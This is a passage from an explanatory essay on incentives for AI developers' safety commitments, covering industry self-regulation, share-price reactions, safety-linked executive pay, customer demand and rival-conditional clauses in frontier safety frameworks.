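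The nuclear power industry had both. Its association inspected plants and twice passed its own findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that programme highly successful in a book, though he made no comparison like King and Lenox's. The White House Accord has outside auditors but no regulator yet that must act on their findings. AI also has no equivalent of the pollution reports, so a researcher could not easily repeat the chemical study on the companies that signed.

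### Share prices, executive pay and customers

If investors rewarded safety, a careful company's shares should rise when it announces a costly precaution. Economists usually test such claims by subtracting the movement they would have expected anyway, given the rest of the market:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

No study of this kind seems to exist for ethics announcements by the leading AI developers. Many of them were private for most of the period, and news about AI safety usually coincides with other news. Google deleted its weapons pledge on the day its parent company, Alphabet, reported quarterly results. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% the next day, but commentators blamed slow growth in cloud computing and heavy spending plans. The 8% rise in Anthropic's shares after Amodei announced a training delay is also hard to interpret, because the shares had begun trading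 only that month and investors had little basis for an expected return.

Executives could lose less money by taking a precaution if their pay depended partly on safety. In the closest known example, Microsoft said in 2024, after several serious breaches, that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on meeting cybersecurity goals. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received about $5 million less, but his total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly in shares. No leading developer seems to have published a formula that ties executives' pay to the safety of its AI models. Executives who own large amounts of stock therefore still have a strong personal reason to launch on time.

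There is also little evidence about customers. The surge in downloads of Claude suggests that some people liked Anthropic's stand, or at least heard about the company because of it. But the app is free, whereas business customers had money at stake, and those who contacted Anthropic were mostly afraid of being associated with it. Business buyers seem to value disclosure about data and legal risks, which protects them directly. No one knows whether they would pay more for a model that is less dangerous to other people, and a survey alone would not settle it, because people readily say they would pay for things they never buy. A developer could find out by offering the same model at two prices, with the higher price funding an independent safety audit.

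### Promises that depend on rivals

Without a clear reward for caution, companies worry about losing business to less careful rivals. Several have therefore reserved the right to do less if rivals do less, including OpenAI in its 2025 framework and Anthropic in its rewritten scaling policy. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

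Such a clause can be sensible. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, one company's safeguards inconvenience its customers and protect hardly anyone. The clause may also discourage the rival from dropping its safeguards first. For example, if each week's head start is worth $5 million in sales, a rival that expects to be alone in the market for ten weeks stands to gain $50 million, but only $10 million if it expects competitors to match it after two weeks.

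The argument works much less well for accidents and loss of control, because those risks add up. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. This removes almost all of that developer's share of the danger, even if the other four change nothing. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor excuse for adding to the risk. The case for stopping is weaker if the others speed up to take its customers, or if they needed the safety research it was doing.

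Conditional clauses also give companies an incentive to judge each other's safeguards harshly. Each company decides whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough, usually knowing little about them because competitors redact the details. Two companies could each relax their rules in the mistaken belief that the other already had. OpenAI's clause reduces this danger somewhat by requiring the company to stay more protective than its rival, which should keep the two from leading each other to abandon safeguards entirely. Companies could reduce it further by having an outside evaluator confirm the rival's lapse first, and by restoring their old safeguards when the rival improves its own.

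No developer seems to have publicly invoked one of these clauses yet, and companies have sometimes held back when they did not have to. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms although competitors were ready to take its place. Mowshowitz read its share filing as saying that it would not slow down on its own, but five weeks later Amodei announced a training delay without waiting for anyone else. The clauses leave such decisions to executives, who can do more or less than their written promises require.
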